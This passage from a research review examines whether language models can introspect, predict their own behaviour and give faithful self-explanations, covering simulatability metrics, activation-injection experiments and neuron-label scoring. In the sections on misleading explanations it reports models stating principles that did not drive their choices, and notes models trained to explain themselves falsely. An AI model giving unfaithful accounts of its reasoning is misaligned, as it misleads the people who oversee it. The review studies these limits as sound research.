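GPT-5.2's forecasts did come closer by this measure, but the comparison is between two prompts to one model. Without an outside predictor, it cannot show whether the model has information about itself that others lack. The prompts also differ in more than the request for a forecast. The forecasting prompt mentions detailed step-by-step reasoning and tells the model to focus on its particular biases as an AI model. The team did not run a control prompt with the same wording about a different AI system, which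 would show whether the reference to the model itself matters.

The evidence that wider attention explains the improvement is also thin. Naphade and colleagues measured Qwen3-32B's leaning towards option A or B at each layer. In the example they show, the forecasting run and the direct run diverged at layer 60. They then put the forecasting run's attention pattern into the direct run. This reproduced 23.9% of the shift in logits (the scores the model turns into probabilities) between the two runs, so about three quarters of the shift must come from something else.

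Across all the dilemmas, attention at layer 60 was reliably more spread out in forecasting runs. The paper contradicts itself on this point. It says its claim requires lower entropy (less spread) in those runs, then reports higher entropy as confirmation. Either way, wider attention isn't specific to self-knowledge.

The team also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. The model then became better at predicting its first or second word, though it had never trained on questions of that form. Simple association may explain this. A model that has learned to produce a certain word after a certain question may produce it whenever that question appears in the prompt, even inside a request to predict the word.

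### Self-descriptions that fit other models

If a model's statements about itself come from general knowledge of AI systems, they should fit other models nearly as well. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using 12 models and nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. The models had to forecast rates rather than single answers. In one evaluation, a model forecasts how often it will abandon a correct answer in each exam subject when a user objects. The score is the correlation between the forecast and measured rates.

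| What the prompt contained | Model asked about itself | Same model asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' forecasts about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The last column has an advantage because averaging several forecasts removes some of their noise. Blandfort and Pawar also compared single models, and found that a model's forecasts from the exact questions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's. When the prompt contained only a description, however, models' forecasts of their own harmful behaviour were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than their forecasts for AI agents in general.

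A model can't show self-knowledge on behaviour that all models share, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was to know. They took the correlation $r_{\text{pool}}$ between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and the highest correlation $c$ that noise in the measurements would allow. The model-specific share of the variation is then

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

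This was only about 0.04 for exam performance, because models find the same subjects hard, but up to about 0.97 for rule-breaking while using tools. Failure at self-prediction on exam performance therefore means little. There was a lot to know on the tool-use tasks, but the model saw only the start of each interaction and would have had to anticipate the rest.

These results are compatible with the ones on single answers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach a model to report a single answer because the answer forms during the forward pass that produces it. A rate over hundreds of prompts, however, is not contained in any single pass.

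But a model's advantage in predicting itself can disappear on single prompts too. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama to forecast the effects of prompt edits, both on themselves and on each other. For both targets, the other model forecast these effects as well as the target did. On the related task of explaining behaviour in words, however, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an advantage for the model itself.

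*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) illustrates how easily similarity can be mistaken for self-knowledge. In the study, ten models wrote descriptions of themselves. Other models then answered 110 questions about preferences with each description in their prompts, and their choices were compared with those of the model that wrote it. After reading its own description, DeepSeek V3 matched its original choices at 0.929, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while GLM-4.5-Air matched them at only 0.831 after reading the same text. This gap does not show that DeepSeek V3 recognised something in the description that GLM could not, because the description moved both models away from the original choices. Without the description, GLM had matched them at 0.886, and a fresh copy of a model typically matches its original at about 0.98.

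Guo and colleagues have the best evidence that similarity does not fully explain self-prediction. They compared the current model with a near-copy, the same model before training, and where the two disagreed, the forecasts still mostly matched the current version. They also ruled out the possibility that the new behaviour was simply easier for any outside model to learn. So the forecasts depended on something about the current model that the training labels did not contain. Training may have changed both the model's answer and its forecast by changing how it reads a question, which would count as introspection under some definitions but not others.

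### Introspection at equal cost

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. In the paper's example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then correctly infers from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low.

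Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition admits too much. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows the person the thermometer on waking. The person can then report a fever correctly, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any process of equal or lower computational cost that an outsider without special knowledge could use. If $R$ is reliability and $C$ is computational cost, a model's process $M$ counts as introspection when

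$$R(M) > R(Q) \quad \text{for every outside process } Q \text{ with } C(Q) \le C(M)$$

The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. An outsider may also be able to get the same information from a compute-heavy analysis of the activations, as long as no method that uses equally little compute works as well. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

Song, Lederman and colleagues cite the results of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged access, but their own definition, read literally, would exclude the forecasts in that study. The definition allows an outsider to prompt the model. At temperature 0, an outsider who wants the second character of the model's answer can ask the ordinary question and read it off, with perfect reliability and about as much computation as asking for a forecast. The definition could avoid this by barring the outsider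 from running that exact prompt, but it doesn't.

To test the lightweight definition, they asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or just a sentence. The subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1.

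The actual temperature affected the models' reports much less than the wording did. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low temperature after writing a factual one. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

The team then took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and compared judgements from the model that had just written each sentence, the same model in a new conversation, and the other models. None did better than chance, and the model that had just written the sentence had no advantage over the others.

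A tie at chance is weak evidence against special access, since it shows only that no model could do the task. Temperature is also an odd thing to introspect on, because software applies it after the network has finished its computation for each token, so it can affect later activations only through the tokens it helped to pick. A model could still have an advantage if it detected tokens in the text to which it had assigned low probability, but these models showed no sign of doing so.

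### Passing a test from the text alone

Other tests concern states that do exist in the activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) ran a model on sentences that describe right or wrong actions and used a probe to sort the model's activations into two groups. They then showed the model some of the sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. Since the labels come from the model's own activations, success looks like self-monitoring.

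Singh and colleagues point out that the probe had learned to separate right from wrong actions, so a model can usually get the label by judging the action. To remove this shortcut, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, which then picked out a definite pattern in the activations that no longer corresponded to morality. The accuracy of two Llama models fell close to what they would get by always giving the most common label. The drop could also mean that the models had too few examples to learn an arbitrary pattern. In another version, the labels come from the main direction in which the activations vary. They found that a simple classifier could predict these labels about as well as the models did, using only the numbers that represent the input tokens before the first layer.

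They found the same problem in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who asked models which of two conflicting facts was dominant in their activations, such as a learned fact and a false one in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B correctly predicted the strength of the learned fact 48% of the time, while a classifier given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 57% of the time. For the strength of the false fact, both were less accurate than always giving the most common answer.

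Singh and colleagues state the requirement in terms of information. If $t$ is the input, $h(t)$ the hidden states and $y$ the label, then $I(t;y)$, the information the input carries about the label, should be low and $I(h(t);y)$ should be high. No such test could meet this requirement literally, because with fixed weights the input determines the hidden states and so carries at least as much information about the label as they do. The requirement makes sense only if it refers to what an outsider can extract with little computation, without running the model. That brings it close to the definition based on the amount of computation.

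Researchers can avoid the problem by changing a model's activations directly, so that nothing in the prompt reveals the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept while a model was running and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

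Singh and colleagues suspect that models detect anything unusual, wherever it comes from. They added a condition that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, which could detect injected concepts, also reported an injection in this condition. When the team offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two conditions apart. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) likewise argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect that something is wrong but can't reliably identify it, and tend to guess common words such as "apple".

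Singh and colleagues had no access to the internals of the Claude models that Lindsey used, so the criticism may not apply to those models. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could copy a sentence while naming a concept injected at the same tokens, which suggests they kept text and injected content at least partly separate.

### Self-modelling without awareness

Lindsey accepts that models predict their own behavior better than other models predict it, and he thinks this is because each model has access to the abstractions it has learned. But he doesn't think the results of Binder and colleagues or of Song, Hu and Mahowald show that models are explicitly aware of how they process anything. He would call a correct report such as "given this prompt, I would answer that" self-modelling, and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

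In earlier work, Lindsey and colleagues found that a model appears to use one mechanism to judge whether it knows about a person or thing and a separate one to retrieve the facts. The model can therefore say correctly that it knows something without checking whether it has the facts.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state by reading what it has already written doesn't qualify. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. If researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word is now the most probable. The report would be accurate and have the right cause,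 but it would fail the fourth criterion because the model hadn't represented itself as thinking about love beforehand. Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence on this criterion.

The definitions therefore disagree about the forecasts that started the debate.

| Definition | What introspection requires | Does a correct forecast of one's own answer count? |
|---|---|---|
| Comşa and Shanahan | An accurate report caused by the state it describes | Yes, if the processing behind the answer also causes the forecast |
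| Binder and colleagues | Facts that an outsider cannot derive from the training data | Yes, if a trained outsider does worse |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | More reliability than any outside process of equal or lower cost | Not if the outsider may simply run the prompt |
| Lindsey | Accuracy, causal dependence, an internal route and a representation of the state as one's own | No, this is self-modelling |
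| Singh and colleagues | A separate process that takes other internal processes as its input | Not by itself |

In *Introspection in LLMs*, Ackerman prefers to rely less on what models say about themselves. He tests whether they can use information about their own states to guide their actions, as researchers do with animals.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* counts any self-report that matches the model's behaviour as accurate, whether it draws on internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of language models, because accuracy matters more than its source to anyone who only wants reliable forecasts. Even by this standard, recent models miss simple cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem. Each then predicted that adding a short misleading statement to the prompt would not change its answer. With the statement added,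 GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini did so in all ten.

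## Whether a model's explanations help others predict it

A self-prediction covers one input. An explanation should be more useful, because someone who knows why a model gave one answer can work out what it would do in similar cases. If a model rejects a loan application and says the applicant's income is too low, a reader will expect it to approve the same application with a much higher income.

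### Simulatability

A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two ways to test whether explanations help with this. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one. Later researchers mostly reversed the second test by choosing the change themselves and asking people to predict the new output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, believed they were the first to measure counterfactual simulatability for machine-learning models. They also balanced their test data between cases the model got right and wrong, so that people couldn't do well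 just by knowing the right answers.

A good score can still have little to do with the explanation. The observer might have guessed the output from the input alone, or the explanation might simply state it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, dealt with the first problem by subtracting the observer's accuracy without the explanation. For the second, they called an explanation leaking if the observer could name the output after reading only the explanation. They calculated the average gain separately for non-leaking explanations ($\text{LAS}_0$) and leaking ones ($\text{LAS}_1$), and gave the two equal weight:

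$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right)$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 10 don't leak and add nothing. The average gain is 27 points, but the adjusted score is 15. The adjustment matters because leaking is common. Even explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another.

An explanation is less likely to give the output away if the observer has to predict the model's answer to a different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested language models' written explanations this way. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly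 eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

Let $C^*$ be the new questions to which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ the answer a reader infers for question $x'$, and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer. Chen and colleagues call the share of correct inferences the explanation's precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o(x')\right]$$

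They also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions in $C^*$. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it has implications for a wider range of questions.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, which Chen and colleagues considered low. The measure can detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when they forced a model to justify an answer it had not chosen. But they did not measure how well people predicted the model without an explanation, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

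A model can score well on simulatability and still behave badly. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses simulatability as a training objective, gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The rule is poor, but if the model states it accurately, users can predict which harmless prompts it will refuse and which harmful ones it will answer.

### Small changes to people in a table

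In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues added a baseline to the tests on new questions. They used seven existing datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees who leave their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. For example, a target model might read about a married woman aged 18 to 30 with an entry-level research job, a low salary and three to five years at the company. It says whether she is likely to leave soon and explains why. Another language model, the predictor, sees the description and the target's answer, then forecasts the target's answer about a second employee, once without the explanation and once with it.

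Outside the moral dilemmas, the second person comes from the same dataset and differs from the first in at most two attributes. Earlier researchers had often asked language models to write the new questions, but those questions could require information that the explanation didn't give. For example, a model might answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor also needs the target's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. The language models' edits could also produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

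The team tested 18 target models and used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, 7,000 in all. They averaged the results over five predictors to avoid relying on the quirks of one. Since a predictor that is already accurate has less room to improve, they divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

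Normalised simulatability gain is the share of the gap between forecasters' accuracy and 100% that a model's explanations close. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they close 10 points of a 30-point gap, so the gain is a third. A gain of 1 would mean perfect forecasts, and a negative gain means that the explanations made the forecasts worse.

Each of the 18 models gave explanations that, on average, helped others predict its behaviour. The raw gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gain from 11.0% to 36.5%.

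| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The gain rose steadily with size in the Qwen family, but a Gemma model with 4 billion weights had the highest score overall. The largest commercial models did not consistently outscore smaller ones. More reasoning before the answer made little difference.

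Some of the gain may not come from information about the target. When the target gave the same answer to both questions, predictors without the explanation wrongly forecast a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. With the explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues count this reduction in errors as a benefit of the explanations. But a rule that always forecasts no change would never make this error, so an explanation might reduce it simply by making the predictor less inclined to expect a change, even if it contains no accurate information about how the target weighs the facts.

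### When explanations mislead

The normalised gain also varied widely between datasets. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made forecasts worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%.

GPT-5.2 gave one of the clearest examples of a misleading explanation. In the dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women, although the stated principle has nothing to do with sex. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

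Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rates they list for ten models range from 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. The two smallest models had the highest rates, and GPT-5.2 had a rate of 7.7%. The term is a little too strong, because the count includes cases where the predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation.

The tables give little evidence that models mislead mainly about sensitive attributes, although GPT-5.2 seemed to do so. On the income questions, highly misleading explanations were no more common when the second person differed in race, sex or age. On the breast cancer questions, they were 1.83 times as common when the second patient differed in whether she had received radiation therapy. Models may find some medical or economic factors hard to put into words. None of the models had an obvious reason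 to hide anything, unlike models that researchers have trained to explain themselves falsely.

Randomness in the targets' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. The team ran two targets many times on each question to work out how well a predictor could do if it always knew the target's most likely answer. Such a predictor would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with the actual gains of 35.6% and 34.9% from the models' explanations.

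### Another model's reasons

Any sensible explanation of an answer might help a predictor, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer to the original question.

| Target family | Gain with the target's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
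| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

The target's own explanation helped predictors more than another model's did in every model family. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave, but GPT-5.2 emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet listed her low salary, junior position, age and education. GPT-5.2 predicted that a second employee, who had more education and had been at the company longer, would stay. All five predictors forecast this answer correctly when given GPT-5.2's explanation and incorrectly when given Sonnet's.

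The differences are small, though. Explanations from another model produced about nine-tenths of the gain in each family, and the differences in normalised gain correspond to only about 0.5 to just over 1 percentage point of accuracy. Differences that small depend on details of the comparison. According to the main text, the team excluded predictors related to either the target or the explainer, but the formula in the appendix excludes only those related to the explainer when explanations are swapped. Read literally, the formula would average the two conditions over different sets of predictors, whose accuracy with explanations ranges from 77% to 84%.

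Many of these models write out reasoning before they answer, and a model could copy its reasons from that text, which an outsider has not seen. The advantage, if it is real, does not depend on this separate reasoning. The Gemma models do none and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five. The team also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off and swapped their explanations with each other. Each model's own explanations were still better than the other's, by 3.4 points for Sonnet and 8.9 for GPT-5.2. The advantage might still depend on reasoning written in the explanation itself, because the models sometimes explained before they answered and could base the answer on what they had just written.

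Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves, and that their explanations contain information an observer couldn't derive from inputs and outputs. The swap test doesn't establish this, because the other model was explaining its own answer, which happened to be the same, and had never seen any record of the target's behaviour. In the cross-prediction experiments of Binder and colleagues, the outsider had trained on thousands of the target's answers. An outsider that had read a few hundred of GPT-5.2's forecasts about employees might well have noticed how much weight GPT-5.2 gives to time at the company. The swaps also don't address the similarity objection, because every outside explainer came from a different model family, and a near-copy of the target might have explained its answers just as well.

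The test shows that differences between models' explanations match differences in their behaviour. This is evidence that the explanations are somewhat faithful, wherever the knowledge in them comes from.

### Unexpected behaviour in conversations

Karvonen and colleagues got a less favourable result with the prompt edits they had used to train self-prediction. To collect these edits, they ran a target model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigator model looked for unexpected behaviour and tested possible causes by editing the prompt and running the target again. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. The code adds a number called "min" to a random number below "max", so when "max" is 10 and "min" is 2 it returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed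 the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 runs.

For each test item, a predictor judges whether a proposed edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. The team discarded items with changes between those thresholds. Five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged the items after reading either the conversation alone or the conversation and the target's explanation of its behaviour.

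The explanations did not help any of the five predictors, either for Qwen3-8B or for Qwen3.5-397B, which has about fifty times as many weights.

The team then trained both target models on tens of thousands of the investigator's explanations, which listed causes and the experiments that supported them. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone. The models had learned to list specific edits as ones that would change their behaviour, but the lists were often wrong.

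In a separate test, Qwen3-8B read posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong, along with a line giving the user's opinion, then gave a verdict and explained it. Before training, its explanations almost never mentioned the user's opinion. After training, they attributed the verdict to the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 82% of the cases where it had not. This suggests the model had learned that people's opinions are a common cause of verdicts, but not how to tell when one had influenced its own. The larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, with rates of 61% and 31%.

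Explanations drawn from the targets' activations did no better than the untrained models' own explanations. The team gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders and the natural-language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and none improved its forecasts over reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language descriptions included this causal connection only 0.6% of the time. This makes it less likely that the null result is specific to self-explanation. The items may be very hard for any method that cannot run the edit.

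### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the task explains the difference from the earlier result, and two studies by Hong and Roth show how much the task can matter.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and created follow-up questions in seven ways, such as replacing a key term with a related one or changing "all" to "some". Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker predictor by about 30 points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The kind of follow-up that best showed a benefit also depended on the predictor. The stronger predictor had little to gain when the follow-up added background facts to the question, because it already did relatively well on those questions without an explanation.

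In the second study of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then had to predict each model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. Showing GPT-5 mini the reasoning that the model wrote before its first answer raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while showing it an explanation written after the answer raised accuracy by only 3 to 4.5 points.

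Feature attributions identify the parts of the input that most affect the answer when altered. Telling the predictor which sentence mattered most raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 points, much more than giving it the target's after-the-fact explanation did. Naming the most important word had almost no effect. When another language model rewrote the attributed evidence as one fluent sentence, the gain fell to about 2 points, so the useful part was the content of the passage, not the readability of the explanation.

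| Study | What the target does | Gain in accuracy from its own explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Classifies people and resolves dilemmas | 4 to 11 points |
| Hong and Roth, general knowledge | Answers yes or no | About 15 or 30 points, depending on the predictor |
| Hong and Roth, passages | Finds an answer in a text | 3 to 4.5 points if written after the answer, 18 to 24 if before |
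| Karvonen and colleagues | Behaves unexpectedly in conversations | None before training |

The passage study shows that a large gain can come mostly from information about the task. Llama 3 8B's written reasoning raised the predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was forecasting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was forecasting the other two models. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama. In one example, a target wrote that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question asked when that office was founded. Given this explanation, the predictor switched from inventing a date to forecasting that the target would give no answer. The explanation was useful because it contained a fact about the passage, which would have helped to predict any careful reader.

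The tables make it easy to give a useful explanation. The six about people or bank customers have 8 to 13 attributes, all included in the target's question. An explanation that names the two or three it relied on helps the predictor with almost every possible change. In a conversation, an unexpected behaviour can have a cause that the model would be unlikely to identify. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, this time with reasoning switched on, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the beginning of the list, the model always picked it, and its reasoning included the claim that the show had been a big hit. When the team moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs.

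Karvonen and colleagues' choice of items adds to the difficulty. They looked for surprising behaviour, so the items include few ordinary cases in which a model's obvious reason is the right one. Even the edits that made no difference had seemed promising enough for the investigator to test. The predictor therefore has to choose between a true cause and other plausible ones, so a plausible explanation helps little. The predictor has also read the target's full response before it sees any explanation, whereas the predictors in the table study had seen only a short answer.

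The use of stronger predictors also explains part of the difference, but probably a smaller part. In the table study, explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker predictors by 11 or 12 points and that of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash by about 5. After normalising for starting accuracy, the gain was still smaller for the stronger two, at a little under a quarter compared with about a third for the weaker three. Claude Opus 4.8 is stronger still, so it might have gained less. But that wouldn't explain why the untrained models' explanations also failed to help Gemma 3 12B.

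Mayne and colleagues have some direct evidence that the task affects how much explanations help. They repeated their test with the same five predictors on questions about social stereotypes, written as short stories instead of table entries. In one, a professor and a truck driver both help to raise money, and the question is which of them is incompetent. A language model generated the changed versions of the questions. The normalised gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both on the main datasets. These gains are close to the 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, which also don't come from a table of attributes. But both sets of questions deal with ethics or prejudice, where training pushes models more strongly to present their choices in an acceptable way, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the format from that of the subject.

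### Human readers

Most of these predictors are language models, because people are slow and expensive, though language models may not be good substitutes. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's inferences from an explanation agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other. But on the general-knowledge questions that Hong and Roth also gave to people, their language-model predictor made the same yes-or-no forecast as the human participants only about 60% of the time.

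A language model may also ignore the explanation and do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how text classifiers had labelled film reviews, short biographies and other texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. With only a description of the task and the names of the labels, predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations added little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method associated dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave only academic words that counted against the dentist label. The predictor's average score was 71.2% with either method.

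Replacing the labels with neutral names such as "Class_0" forces the predictor to use the explanation, but it creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues found that the best-scoring explanation then only revealed which name stood for which label, and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

If a predictor ignores explanations, even good explanations will look useless. This probably doesn't fully explain the results of Karvonen and colleagues, because their strongest predictors became less accurate after reading the trained models' explanations, so those predictors must have been using the explanations.

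When 28 people took Hong and Roth's general-knowledge test, their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or 14 more correct forecasts out of 700. The much larger gains of the language models may come partly from the scoring. Unlike the people, the models could decline to guess, and the study seems to have counted this as a wrong forecast, since the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations on one set of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would average 50%. An explanation could therefore raise a model's score just by getting it to answer.

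The participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Their average confidence rating rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question, but some readers abandoned a correct forecast because of a persuasive detail. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one reader concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

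Readers can't rely on how convincing an explanation is, either. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between an explanation's precision and how plausible people judged it to be. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original one. Models had to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Rationale-guided prompting led them to make smaller edits to the parts of the text that people also considered important, but those edits changed the models' decisions less often.

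## Explanations of neurons and activations scored by prediction

Researchers also write explanations of a model's parts, such as a short label for a neuron or a paragraph describing the activations at one token. They usually test an explanation by checking whether someone who has read it can predict the activations. But an explanation can pass this test and still be little help in predicting the model's output.

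### Scoring a label by simulation

Bills, Cammarata, Mossing and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test at OpenAI in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They applied it to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was highly active, with the activation shown for each token, and wrote a label. In a separate run, GPT-4 saw only the label and some new passages and estimated the neuron's activation at every token, which the team called simulation. The score is the correlation between the simulated activations $s$ and the real ones $a$:

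$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(s, a)}{\sigma_s \, \sigma_a}$$

A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

Most labels scored poorly. Only 1.7% of the neurons had a label that scored above 0.7 on a mix of random passages and passages that strongly activated the neuron. On random passages alone, the share was 0.2%.

The choice of test passages matters a lot. Suppose GPT-4 labels a neuron "rivers", and researchers test the label on the 50 passages where the neuron is most active and 50 where it is inactive. Using the label, a predictor marks 48 passages in the first group and 2 in the second as active, so it is right 96% of the time.

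In 10,000 ordinary passages, the neuron might be strongly active in 100 about rivers and weakly active in 200 about loans, perhaps because both subjects involve banks. None of the loan passages were among the 50 strongest. Suppose the predictor still predicts activity in 96% of the river passages and 4% of all other passages.

| The neuron is | Passages | Predictor expects activity |
|---|---|---|
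| Strongly active | 100 | 96 |
| Weakly active | 200 | 8 |
| Inactive | 9,700 | 388 |

The predictor predicts activity in 492 passages and is correct for 104 of them (21%). It misses 196 of the 300 passages where the neuron is active. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%, lower than the 97% it would get by always predicting that the neuron is inactive.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted the false positives and false negatives of neuron labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treating each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the model uses them to represent the concepts in their labels. Even the labels that had scored best in the OpenAI study had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect that the labels implied.

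A good simulation score can also come from a coincidence in the data, as with the neuron that might respond to doctors or to men. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), the OpenAI team acknowledged that its test cannot distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something correlated with what it does.

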